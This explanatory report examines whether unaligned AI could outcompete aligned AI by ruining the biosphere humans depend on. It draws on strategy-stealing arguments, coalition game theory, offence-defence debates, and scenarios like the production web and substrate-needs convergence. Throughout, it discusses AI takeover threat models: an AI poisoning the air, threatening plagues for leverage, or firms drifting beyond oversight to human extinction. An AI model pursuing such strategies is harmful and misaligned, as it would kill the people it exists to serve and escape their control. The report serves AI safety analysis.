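# Habitat asymmetry: whether AI could win by destroying the biosphere humans need

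## What the asymmetry is and why it matters

Habitat asymmetry is the difference between what humans need from Earth's environment and what AI systems need to keep running. People need breathable air, tolerable temperatures, fresh water, and the soils, insects and microbes that keep crops growing. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. For now, people install those parts, so anything that killed everyone would eventually stop the computers too. If robots one day run the mines, power stations and chip factories without human help, AI systems could keep running even if the air became unbreathable for humans.

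Suppose two groups of AI systems compete for land, energy and raw materials. One serves people and has to keep them alive, so it must spare farmland, limit pollution from its factories and guard its people against attack. The other has no such duties, so it can build wherever is cheapest and pollute a river or the whole atmosphere if that helps. The question is whether this freedom would let it win, even from a weak starting position.

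An *aligned AI* tries to do what the people it serves want, including keeping them alive. An *unaligned AI* pursues goals of its own that give no weight to human survival, though it need not be hostile. A common example is an imaginary system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which treats forests and cities as raw material. Real systems could easily fall somewhere between, caring about people a little or obeying them some of the time, but the two extremes make the competition easier to think about.

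### The strategy-stealing assumption

Discussions usually start with an argument that unaligned AI would gain little. In his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes. Christiano credits the argument for this hope to Jessica Taylor, who worked on coalitions in games. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and together they keep their 99%.

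Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that gains about as much. "Stealing" here means copying. The humans must gain *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power whose use they can decide later, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

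The assumption looks reasonable for most ways of getting rich. If an unaligned AI makes money through a clever investment, an aligned AI can make the same investment and pay the proceeds into a different account. Christiano offers no proof of the assumption and says outright that it "isn't really true". He thinks it is close enough to true to act on, provided people then study how it fails.

A good deal of thinking about AI safety relies on this assumption. If it holds, the builders of safe AI only have to keep pace with rivals, without outclassing every possible one or taking over the world first to stop them from appearing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on strategies for building safer AI, calls this standard performance competitiveness. A proposal fails it if other AI systems that might exist would easily outcompete the resulting model. Christiano speaks of "lowered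 goalposts" and says they are an important part of why he thinks alignment is solvable. If habitat asymmetry breaks the assumption, keeping pace is no longer enough. An aligned AI could match its rival in skill and capital and still lose ground because it has to look after people.

Two commenters on Christiano's essay raised doubts about how much the assumption would help even if it were true. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that a united human side with 99% of the resources and working alignment would probably keep its 99%, but was unsure how the world would get there. In the futures he usually worries about, people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, and unaligned AI ends up with the majority. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, complained that people conflate two claims: that humans can capture a similar amount of influence, and that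 capturing it leads to an acceptable outcome. Environmental damage could make the second claim false even if the first is true, because aligned AI systems might keep nearly all the world's factories while the people they serve die.

### Human fragility

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that nobody learns to build aligned AI at all. The fourth, "Human fragility", introduces the idea of habitat asymmetry in four short paragraphs.

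He argues that AI systems aligned with humans may want to keep them alive, partly because humans prefer being alive. A less obvious reason is that people may need to survive to have the time and space to work out what they really want and to tell their AI what to do. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no need to keep humans alive, so it could "get a leg up" on them by threatening to release an engineered plague, or by "trashing natural ecosystems that humans rely on".

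The asymmetry may also go the other way. Values implemented in machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, and that dependence may be more or less of a liability than human dependence on ecosystems.

Christiano thinks the fundamental problem is that "do what this human wants" is a short, simple description of a goal only for an agent that has access to the human. If the human is killed, the goal is no longer defined. This dependence on the human is a large liability that an agent making paperclips doesn't have. He mentions one extreme remedy, storing people and reviving them later, but says the world will almost certainly not need it.

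*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a short essay that explains the assumption through competing hedge funds, identifies the same weakness by starting from the definition of power. An AI system's power might increase if all humans were dead, while humanity's obviously would not. The essay tentatively suggests that instead of copying a whole plan, people might steal the patterns of thought that let an AI come up with a clever way to kill everyone, and use them for their own ends. Knowing how an attacker thinks is useful for defence, but humans would still need oxygen and the AI would not.

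The closest equivalent strategy for humans is to attack what machines need, which is why Christiano's caveat matters so much. As long as AI systems rely on human labour, they need to keep humans alive. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper, that reliance would end once AI could do all the work humans do and robots could run the whole supply chain. It could last if the economy kept generating new tasks for people. In the paper's model, the threat humans pose also weakens as AI improves, because a given amount of damage destroys a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output.

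*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats AI systems as lineages under natural selection and reaches a similar conclusion. Human survival limits an AI population that depends entirely on people to restore it after failures, but a sufficiently autonomous population can keep expanding while humans decline. Both papers are theoretical. They suggest that the asymmetry, which favours people while machines need them, could later turn against people, but they can't predict when. The needs of humans and machines would have to diverge greatly before ruining the biosphere made sense for a machine.

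### Three routes from damage to advantage

Christiano's sentence about plagues and ecosystems could mean either that the AI threatens to trash ecosystems or that it actually trashes them. The difference matters because the AI gains in a different way in each case. The AI could also wreck ecosystems without aiming to.

An unaligned group can grow faster if it accepts damage to the biosphere as a by-product. It skips the cost of clean production, builds on land that people would have kept for food, and accepts side effects that an aligned group would have to prevent. The harm to people is incidental, and the group would have the advantage even if nobody were harmed. Christiano's eighth failure, "Recklessness", is similar. Agents that do not care whether the world survives can use productive but risky strategies that cautious agents cannot copy. He doubted that this was a big deal, because killing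 everyone on purpose seems much easier than doing it by accident, though he said this depends on technology and could change.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) is more worried about slow damage. He puts a 35% probability on humanity losing control of one of the first systems with general human-level ability in a way that leads to extinction. He puts a further 50% on a gradual extinction after such systems exist, in which people cede control of the Earth and die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. This would happen as AI automates, one after another, industries that together can sustain an economy without humans.

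A commenter objected that technology powerful enough for this would offer much quicker ways to kill everyone, so industry would hardly have time to do it. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within a decade, but his estimate runs to 2050. His numbers are personal judgements about whether people die out. They do not show that a polluting group of AI systems would beat a clean one, since in his story people mostly hand over the economy without a contest.

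In *deliberate destruction*, the unaligned group spoils the environment to hurt its rivals. It gains nothing directly and probably has to spend effort and damage its own equipment, so the move makes sense only if its rivals lose more. They could lose more because humans are fragile, but if the group depends on human workers, it could destroy itself too.

An agent that threatens destruction gains from the concessions it wins, and its best outcome is that nothing happens to the environment. Christiano treats this separately, as his seventh failure. He imagines that 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and that the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get an even split. The majority cannot copy that strategy, because it does not want the world destroyed. He had no strong view on how severe the problem is but could imagine it being a big deal.

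The rest of this report covers by-product damage to the biosphere and its deliberate destruction. Both depend largely on physical facts: how fast industry can grow, how much damage the biosphere can withstand, and what conditions machines can survive. A threat to destroy the biosphere also depends on whether the other side believes it, which makes it partly a bargaining problem, but nobody can credibly threaten destruction they are physically unable to carry out.

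### What would count as a decisive edge

An advantage can be real without being decisive, as in Christiano's eleventh failure. If an unaligned AI uses all its resources to influence the future while humans use only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence might rise from 1% to about 10%, a large but one-time gain.

A *decisive edge* is an advantage large enough to turn a minority of the world's resources into lasting control of most of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older and better-known term, decisive strategic advantage, requires technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines an economic version as a self-reinforcing lead that the follower eventually cannot feasibly reverse on a timescale that matters. It sets the threshold for severe cases at a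 100-fold gap in income. Its model compares two economic blocs and leaves out alignment failure, so it offers a useful standard of irreversibility but no estimate for the contest between aligned and unaligned AI.

A difference in growth rates can meet the standard because it compounds. In the hedge-fund essay, one firm triples its money every year while the other doubles it. At those rates, the unaligned AI in Christiano's example would go from 1% of the total to half in a little over 11 years, and to 99% in about 23. If its resources grew each year by a factor only 5% larger than the human side's, reaching half would take about 94 years, which would give the majority a long time to notice. Christiano also points out that a large coalition of humans can do more than copy, since "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad".

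Size can also work against the smaller party. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether one country could reach more than 99% of world output without attacking anybody. Its simplest model has output follow

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is then k times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster even with identical technology. If the rest of the world trades as one bloc, a country has to start with more than half of world output to pull away.

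If this applies to AI systems, a small unaligned group would be at a disadvantage. With 1% of output against a united 99%, it would need a k 99 times as large as the majority's just to keep its share. The disadvantage would be smaller if laggards copied technology, which Forethought considers the most convincing objection to its own argument, or if the majority were divided.

Deliberate destruction works differently because it can happen all at once. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources that suffered no damage itself would have to destroy about 99% of the other side's resources to draw level. With 30%, it would have to destroy about 57%. A small group would find it very hard to destroy that many factories and power plants. Christiano's point about having the human in hand suggests an easier path, because the aligned side might stop competing once the people who define its goals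 are dead, however many machines it has left. That depends on how its builders designed it, since an aligned AI instructed to carry on, or to defend any survivors, might remain a formidable opponent.

### A small literature

Very little published work addresses this question. Christiano mentions ecosystems in half a sentence. The much larger literature on AI and the environment is about the harm that AI does to nature and people. *Expert Assessment* (2025) defines the systemic environmental risks of AI as large-scale harms to climate, biodiversity, fresh water and other Earth system processes, which arise mostly from how societies build AI into their economies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the environmental harm category includes the energy consumption of data centres and the carbon footprint of hardware. Neither definition includes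 a party that gains from the harm.

The evidence has to come from several fields, and in most of them researchers took up these questions for other reasons. Game theory helps explain when a minority can exploit a strategy that the majority will not copy, and growth economics helps explain how much speed an actor gains by ignoring damage. Earth-system science can estimate how much industry would make the planet unlivable. Studies of data centres and chip supply show what machines still need from a working planet. Simulations with AI agents give some idea of how such systems treat a shared resource, and trials of sealed habitats test whether people could live without the biosphere.

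## Whether game theory predicts a decisive edge

The argument that humans with 99% of the world's resources should keep 99% of the future comes from game theory in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. She worked out how much power a group can guarantee itself when it doesn't know which way of gathering resources will work best. Her proof requires that every player has the same moves with the same consequences. An AI that can do without air wouldn't meet that requirement, because it could make the air unbreathable and survive, while humans would die if they did the same.

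### Taylor's two theorems

In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and then receives a share of a fixed prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. They depend on the players' actions and can also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if the players' identities make no difference, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Players can form coalitions and choose their actions together, possibly at random.

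Taylor first proved that a majority can sometimes take nearly everything. In her example, each player picks one of k options, and those who picked the most popular option split the prize. The members of a coalition with more than half the players select an option at random and all choose it. Outsiders have a 1-in-k chance of guessing it, so with a thousand options they can expect at most a thousandth of the prize between them. No strategy can therefore guarantee a minority a decent share in every game, so Taylor concentrated on strategies for majorities.

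Christiano relies on her other theorem, which applies to a coalition that has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows how the others will play. Such a coalition can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With k = 100, a coalition of 99 players out of 100 can secure at least 99% on average.

The proof is a detailed version of the copying argument that Christiano later borrowed. Suppose one of 100 players is an unaligned AI that chooses at random among several plans. Each of the other 99 players independently chooses among the same plans with the same odds. The AI then differs from the rest only in its identity, which has no effect in a symmetric game, so every player's expected share is 1%, however good the AI's plans are.

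This result guarantees the majority only a share in proportion to its size, and for some sizes it guarantees less. In one example, five players each pick red or blue, and everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, to be split among the others. Two players who always pick different colours will beat the other three. The pair gains three dollars if the three all pick the same colour, and 50 cents if they split. When this is rescaled into a unit-sum game, three-fifths of the players get at most half the prize. The problem doesn't arise at 99 to 1, because the majority divides evenly into groups the size of the minority.

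Taylor thought a small coalition would probably find it easier to spy on a large one than the other way round. Her copying strategy still works in that case, since none of the majority's subgroups needs more secret coordination than the minority has. She was less sure that one agent could copy another's strategy. The best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has, so the majority would have to copy a general method for gathering resources in different circumstances. Taylor said it wasn't obvious how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour. Christiano answered a similar worry from Wei Dai by saying that an aligned AI need not watch its rival, because it can use the same procedure that the rival used to find its strategy.

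That reply addresses failing to understand a strategy. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes this from being unable to carry the strategy out, which is the problem humans face under habitat asymmetry.

### When a move hurts only one side

Suppose one of the 100 players doesn't breathe and can make the atmosphere unbreathable. If the other 99 copy the move, they harm themselves again without harming the first. The same action now affects players differently, so the game is no longer symmetric and Taylor's proof doesn't apply.

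Whether the game is still unit-sum depends on what counts as the prize. Christiano treats the long-run future as roughly fixed because he thinks that what can be achieved depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which people can't yet influence. In his view, present decisions mostly settle whose preferences count (or cause extinction). If the prize is the universe's resources, losing Earth's biosphere hardly changes the total, because it is such a tiny part. People who want to go on living would value the biosphere very differently.

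In a comment on Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Taylor's argument requires the relevant games to be zero-sum, where one side's gain is always another's loss. Real conflicts often aren't zero-sum. For example, a small group has less reason than a larger one to contribute to public goods, such as keeping extinction risk low, but it benefits as much as anyone from what larger groups contribute. Breathable air is a public good for every group of humans, but an AI that doesn't need it has no reason to help preserve it.

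None of this means that the minority wins. Without symmetry the theorem gives no guarantee either way, and the outcome depends on how lopsided the damage is. Let the aligned side start with 99 units of resources and the unaligned side with 1. Spoiling the environment destroys a fraction c of the aligned side's resources and a fraction d of the unaligned side's. The unaligned side comes out ahead only if

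99(1 − c) < 1 − d.

If the attacker suffers no damage, c has to exceed 98/99, which gives the earlier figure of about 99%. The same calculation works for other starting positions:

| Unaligned side's starting share | Damage needed if it loses nothing itself | Damage needed if it loses half its own resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| 30% | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| 45% | 18.2% | 59.1% |

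How much a group would have to destroy depends heavily on its starting share of the world's resources. A group with 45% could gain a majority of what remains by destroying a fifth of the other side's resources. A group with 1% would have to destroy about 99.99% of the other side's resources to end up with 99% of what remains.

Smaller attacks could still help the attacker. Destroying 90% of the majority's resources would raise the attacker's share from 1% to about 9%, and a second attack of the same severity would put it narrowly ahead, with 1 unit of resources to the majority's 0.99. But this works only if the majority does nothing between the attacks, when it could rebuild or use force to stop the attacker. The calculation also leaves out the resources used in the attack, and a group with 1% of the world's resources would probably have to use a large part of them for an attack this big.

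### What bad air would cost the aligned side

It is hard to see how an attacker could use bad air to destroy 99% of another side's machines without also destroying its own. Aligned and unaligned AI systems would presumably run on similar chips, in similar buildings, maintained by similar robots. Air can be unbreathable for humans without damaging this equipment, and if it were corrosive enough to ruin one side's machines, it would ruin the other's too.

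Suppose the change in the air destroys a fraction m of all machines, whoever owns them, and the aligned side then spends a fraction p of what it has left on keeping people alive. The two sides have

99(1 − m)(1 − p) and 1 − m

left to compete with. The factor 1 − m appears on both sides and cancels, so the ratio is 99(1 − p) to 1. However much machinery the bad air destroys, only the cost of protecting people shifts the balance. If that cost takes half of everything the aligned side has, its lead falls to 49.5 to 1 and the unaligned share rises to about 2%. Protection would have to cost about 99% before the sides were level, though a smaller cost could still slow the aligned side's growth year after year.

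The aligned side would lose more if people still did much of its work, because it would also lose their labour if they died or had to stay indoors. But in that case the unaligned side would probably still need human workers as well. Once robots can replace those workers, neither side needs human labour to compete.

The aligned side might also keep its 99-to-1 lead in machines but fail to protect people, so that none survive. Taylor's measure would be unchanged, because a share of the prize counts the same whether or not its owner is alive to use it. This is probably the most serious way habitat asymmetry could matter, because it doesn't require a large shift in resources and a majority can't prevent it just by staying bigger.

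### The offence-defence debate

In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. If this balance rarely changed even when technology changed completely, we would have a reason to doubt that AI could find an attack with no workable defence. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) made roughly this argument from long-run data in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*.

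Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. He found the same stability in computer security and biological attacks. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. Reading a human genome became about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to be different needs a lot of evidence.

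Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and a hacker has to keep its own computers secure. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also exposes whoever uses it, so the balance of power may not change much.

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*. He agreed that the question is important and that people rely too much on intuition about it, but he doubted that deaths measure the balance. The balance usually describes a particular pair of states and a particular territory. When defence is strong, wars may last longer and kill more people, as in the First World War. He suggested looking at territory instead. Four states now control about 30% of the world's land, and he was 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of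 100,000 years ago held much less than 1%.

The formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* supports his doubt about deaths. In it, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. If defence has a large advantage, states need few arms to keep the peace, but if offence does, war is likely, though it tends to be short and small. The worst case is an intermediate balance, where states need large armies to deter each other and any war is long and destructive. Deaths could therefore rise or fall as attacking gets easier, and the death rate could stay flat even if the balance changed greatly.

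O'Keefe also argued that a temporary advantage may be enough, since a conquered people gains little if its conqueror later has to defend itself. He also saw an upward trend in the deadliest wars, but a commenter objected that later wars involved more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but barely affected global figures. O'Keefe called this a good point, and after further criticism elsewhere he largely gave up the claim.

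His argument most relevant to habitat asymmetry is a direct objection to Tabarrok's explanation. Humans have weaknesses that an attacking AI may not share, so it might never need a defence against its own weapon. His "crude example" is an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. Humans would have to spend enormous amounts on controlled environments, which might not work, and he thought at least the vast majority of people would probably die. The weapon would pose little threat to an AI that no longer needed human labour. Tabarrok's historical attackers had to worry that their enemies would copy their weapons, but copying this one would not help humans.

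The example supports less than it might seem to, because O'Keefe was asking whether an AI could defeat humanity, not comparing two groups of machines, one of which serves people. His attacker gains mostly because the defenders are human.

Dagon, a commenter on O'Keefe's essay, questioned whether wars between humans are relevant, since at almost any scale "the victor hopes to have a hospitable environment remaining afterward". He suggested looking at how humans have treated rainforests, buffalo and rats. He added that the technology to make the planet unsuitable for today's civilisation already exists, and that the defence so far has been to convince people not to use it.

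O'Keefe took this to refer mainly to nuclear weapons. He agreed that the calculation changes dramatically if an AI doesn't need a habitable Earth, and that relations between species may then be the better model. But he thought attack and defence would still matter, for instance in whether humans could stop an AI from seizing control of those weapons.

In every war in the data, both sides had to live on the planet afterwards, so a flat trend can't show whether an attack by a side that could ruin the air without harming itself would succeed. The data do give some reason to expect that new weapons spread and defenders adapt. That might carry over to a fight over power stations or computer networks, where aligned and unaligned AI have similar things to lose. The data also have a selection effect, because only a civilisation that has survived its wars can compile six centuries of records about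 them.

### Whether defenders can buy their way out

In a follow-up essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, Tabarrok argued that a new weapon can cost a defender at most the price of the cheapest adequate defence. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies will buy any protection that works and costs less than the ship, rather than lose all their carriers. The more valuable the target, the more kinds of defence are worth buying.

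In the case of bad air, this means the aligned side loses the resources it spends on protecting people, provided that protection exists and is in place before the attack. Tabarrok treats high stakes as helpful to defenders because they justify spending more. In a contest for influence, high stakes also help the attacker, because an aligned AI might willingly spend half of what it owned to keep people alive, and its rival would benefit from all of that spending.

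In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known scenario of AI takeover, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that defensive technology would improve along with everything else. He reasons that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. This seems right if the second AI is close behind and has its own factories, but it is less reassuring if the leader is far ahead or the damage goes beyond what filters can remove.

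More investment on both sides might also eventually favour the defender. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models ground invasions and attacks on software. In both cases, extra investment helps the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high enough. If sheltering people worked the same way, a rich enough aligned side could eventually protect everyone. Air may be different because it reaches every building and crop on Earth, so each would need its own protection, whereas an army that holds a border protects everyone behind it.

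### A good approximation or totally false

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes rejected Christiano's conclusion in a comment on the essay *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021). He found it perfectly plausible that humans with aligned AI would end up with half the long-term future if they controlled half the relevant resources and could do anything the unaligned AIs can do. But he called that assumption "more-or-less totally false" and not worth spending time on. Christiano had called it "a good enough approximation" to act on.

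Byrnes's first reason was that unaligned AIs can cause wars, pandemics and food shortages, or remove all the oxygen from the atmosphere, and humans can't do nearly as much harm in return. He also expected people to bicker, be held back by laws, customs and taboos, and lack a coherent idea of what they want. And he thought safety measures could make aligned AI less capable, for example by keeping humans involved in its decisions.

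Byrnes noted that all of this was already in Christiano's essay. They disagree about how much it matters, starting with how well people would cooperate. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient bargains over time, because otherwise there would be changes that everyone preferred, though he concedes that bargaining can fail. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much more pessimistic, arguing that well-behaved AI could fail to stop dangerous AI because attackers have the advantage, people don't trust their own systems enough, and resources are short. He concludes that extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building dangerous AI, may be the only feasible protection. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI can ignore it,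 although its overall conclusion is uncertain.

They also seem to differ on how bad human fragility is. Christiano thought people might be relatively happy to isolate themselves physically from anything scary, but that cutting off contact with each other to avoid manipulation would be a much greater sacrifice. He therefore saw physical fragility as a burden people could bear. Byrnes didn't estimate how hard it would be to survive without oxygen, but he listed the removal of oxygen among the things that make the assumption false.

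Part of the disagreement is about what the assumption is for. Christiano offered it as a default, and wrote that people might eventually stop treating it as one if they found enough ways it could fail. Byrnes had evidently stopped already. *Disentangling Perspectives* takes a middle position. It concludes that Taylor's theorems don't strongly support Christiano's more general model and that the assumption is basically impossible to make true in practice, but that the assumption is still useful for thinking about competition.

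Most readers who answered a poll attached to Christiano's essay sided with Byrnes. The poll asked how likely the assumption was to be a good enough approximation to act on. Of the 23 respondents, 18 put the probability below 50%, and the median was 28%. Byrnes himself answered 20%, which is much milder than his comment. The sample was small and self-selected, and the question covered all the ways the assumption might fail.

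The same is true of Byrnes's verdict. Quarrelsome humans and less capable aligned AI would be problems even if every machine needed oxygen, so someone could agree with him that the assumption is false and still doubt that habitat asymmetry is much of the reason. Only his oxygen example concerns the biosphere, and he didn't say how an AI would remove the oxygen, how long that would take, or how losing it would affect the AI's own machines.

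## Scenarios in which machines make Earth uninhabitable

Several writers have described how machines might end up making Earth uninhabitable. Such a scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent and reveal the assumption that the rest depends on, but it doesn't establish how likely those events are. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because each added step also has to happen. If each of six steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have about a 26% chance of happening.

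The order of events matters most for habitat asymmetry. Machines might win because they ruin the air, water or soil, or ruin them after they have won.

### The Production Web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which humanity dies out although nobody attacks it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Software that can manage a company spreads through nearly every industry, because firms that don't use it fall behind.
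2. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with each other. Robotic factories join them, and together they can operate without any outside supplies. Critch calls this the production web.
3. Software and robots replace the firms' human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. The firms sell people a wealth of goods very cheaply, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. They also trade too fast for regulators to follow.
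5. People eventually realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and bound up with people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them.
6. The firms no longer have to please people. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen gradually run down until humans can't survive.

Critch wrote three versions, which all end the same way. In the second, software takes over engineering before management. In the third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with loose rules boom and the others relax theirs or fall behind. Critch thinks competitive pressure drives the outcome regardless of who takes each step, so fixing one company or one AI system might change little. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the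 straggler catches up. The shared ending partly addresses the worry about long stories, because an outcome that many routes lead to is more likely than any one route.

The story assumes that firms that neglect people outcompete firms that look after them by enough to matter, and that nobody manages to agree on a limit. Christiano questioned the first assumption in a comment on the essay. He argued that an aligned firm would also be fully automated, trade in the same network and produce about as efficiently as possible, so he couldn't see where it would end up acting against its shareholders. The machines in the story still get their electricity and new factories, and he would expect aligned AI to put the same effort into securing food and oxygen if those were desperately scarce.

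Christiano also estimated how far an owner who reinvests less than others would fall behind. If the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests 95%, he reckoned, that owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional to reinvestment, the fall is closer to a third.) Either way, the loss is slow and far too small to give anyone a decisive edge. He thought keeping people safe at their current standard of living would take very little of such an economy's income.

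Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but he thought that neglecting them could bring a real advantage early on. In his account, a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, though it wishes all the other boards would stop cutting theirs. Each company's owners allow it to drift away from what they want. Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing each other to human extinction in this way this century, well below the 50% he gave in 2024 for gradual extinction.

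Christiano replied that such a company is misaligned. If an AI behaves well only when someone has time to check on it, and it knows that its actions will lead to its owner's death, it is a central example of what alignment research is trying to prevent.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would let it happen. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world output of more than $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. Such governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger, and there are few enough of them to make a deal with each other. Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers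 could stop them.

These replies seem strong if every AI does roughly what its owner wants, but much weaker if the firms' systems are unaligned and hide it. Even then, none of the first five steps requires environmental damage. The firms win because they make decisions faster and people come to depend on them. The land and water run down only afterwards. Critch covers this in a single sentence and doesn't explain how industry would use up the oxygen or how long it would take.

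### Selection among self-maintaining machines

Substrate-needs convergence is a theory that machines would eventually destroy life on Earth whatever their designers wanted. A substrate is the material something is made of, which for living things is mostly carbon compounds and for computers mostly silicon and metal. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, developed the argument, and his student Remmelt Ellen (2023) presented it in *The Control Problem*. A later summary that Ellen helped edit, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), breaks it into nine steps:

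1. No system, however intelligent, can fully sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee.
3. Some of the AI's new parts or programs will turn out to be more growth-oriented than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals would take more control than any system can have.
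6. Growth-oriented parts gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines therefore expand until they have destroyed all biological life as a side effect.

In this scenario, machine parts that happen to change their surroundings in ways that produce more of the same parts become more common, without any machine having to plan it. Ellen compares these parts to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cats, even though rats are far more intelligent than the parasite. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite gets a new host. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among machines would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. One reason he gives for this speed is that machines could reproduce their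 hardware in days to months, while humans take decades to grow up. That is a reason to expect fast change, but it doesn't explain the figure of 500 years.

The theory depends on habitat asymmetry at step 7. Ellen points out that making silicon chips involves temperatures above 1,400°C, while computation works best in extreme cold, and either would kill a human. This proves little, because a chip factory keeps the heat inside a furnace and its workers stay at room temperature. Ellen accepts that temperature and pressure can be controlled locally, but he says that machines would need countless other conditions that can't be controlled this way. In a later discussion he mentioned low oxygen, little water and toxic chemicals. Dry air with little oxygen would slow corrosion, but machines could create those conditions inside a sealed building, which would take far fewer resources than changing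 the atmosphere.

The argument depends most on its fifth step. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves the proof for elsewhere and claims only that the theory is plausible. When a commenter asked for the proof, a defender of the theory replied that readers would first have to spend time understanding the shape of the argument.

The best reply is that engineers could suppress the variation that selection needs. Error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes arbitrarily rare over a finite period, and an AI might build something like an immune system to find and remove parts that multiply on their own. *To evolve or not to evolve*, an engineering paper on machines that would build copies of themselves from lunar materials, proposes several safeguards. A central factory would make all the replicators, Earth would control the supply of scarce sodium and chlorine, and the machines' neural networks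 would stay fixed so that they couldn't learn while operating.

Ellen answers that codes protect stored bits, but his machines would keep learning new programs and rebuilding their hardware. He adds that a filter for dangerous parts would leave behind the ones it can't detect. The lunar design largely avoids this problem because its machines can't learn, but being unable to learn would seriously handicap a whole machine civilisation if it had competitors.

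Other readers questioned whether small errors would have to build up. One commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* said the theory assumes an "incompetent superintelligence" that puts too little effort into monitoring itself. The summary's author partly agreed, but said the task is impossible for any intelligence, however much effort it makes. Another commenter noted that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups. A defender of the theory cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, despite inspections and the lessons of two earlier crashes. That accident shows that layers of control can fail, but not that failures must accumulate until control is lost, as step 5 requires.

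A different objection, raised by a commenter on *The Control Problem*, is that machines don't need Earth because they have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that a population of machines can't decide to leave the way a person can. Some would stay and keep growing, so restraint would have to be almost universal. The commenter then asked why there are still cows in India, where the Hindu majority has long refused to eat them. Ellen thought the comparison failed because cows and people need much the same environment and benefit from each other.

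The commenter seems about right to conclude that the pressure is real but that nobody has shown it must overcome every force against it. Even if the theory is correct, it gives unaligned AI no obvious advantage. Step 5 applies to any goal, so an AI built to make paperclips would lose control of its parts just as an AI built to protect people would. People would die, but neither side would have outcompeted the other.

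### The race ending of *AI 2027*

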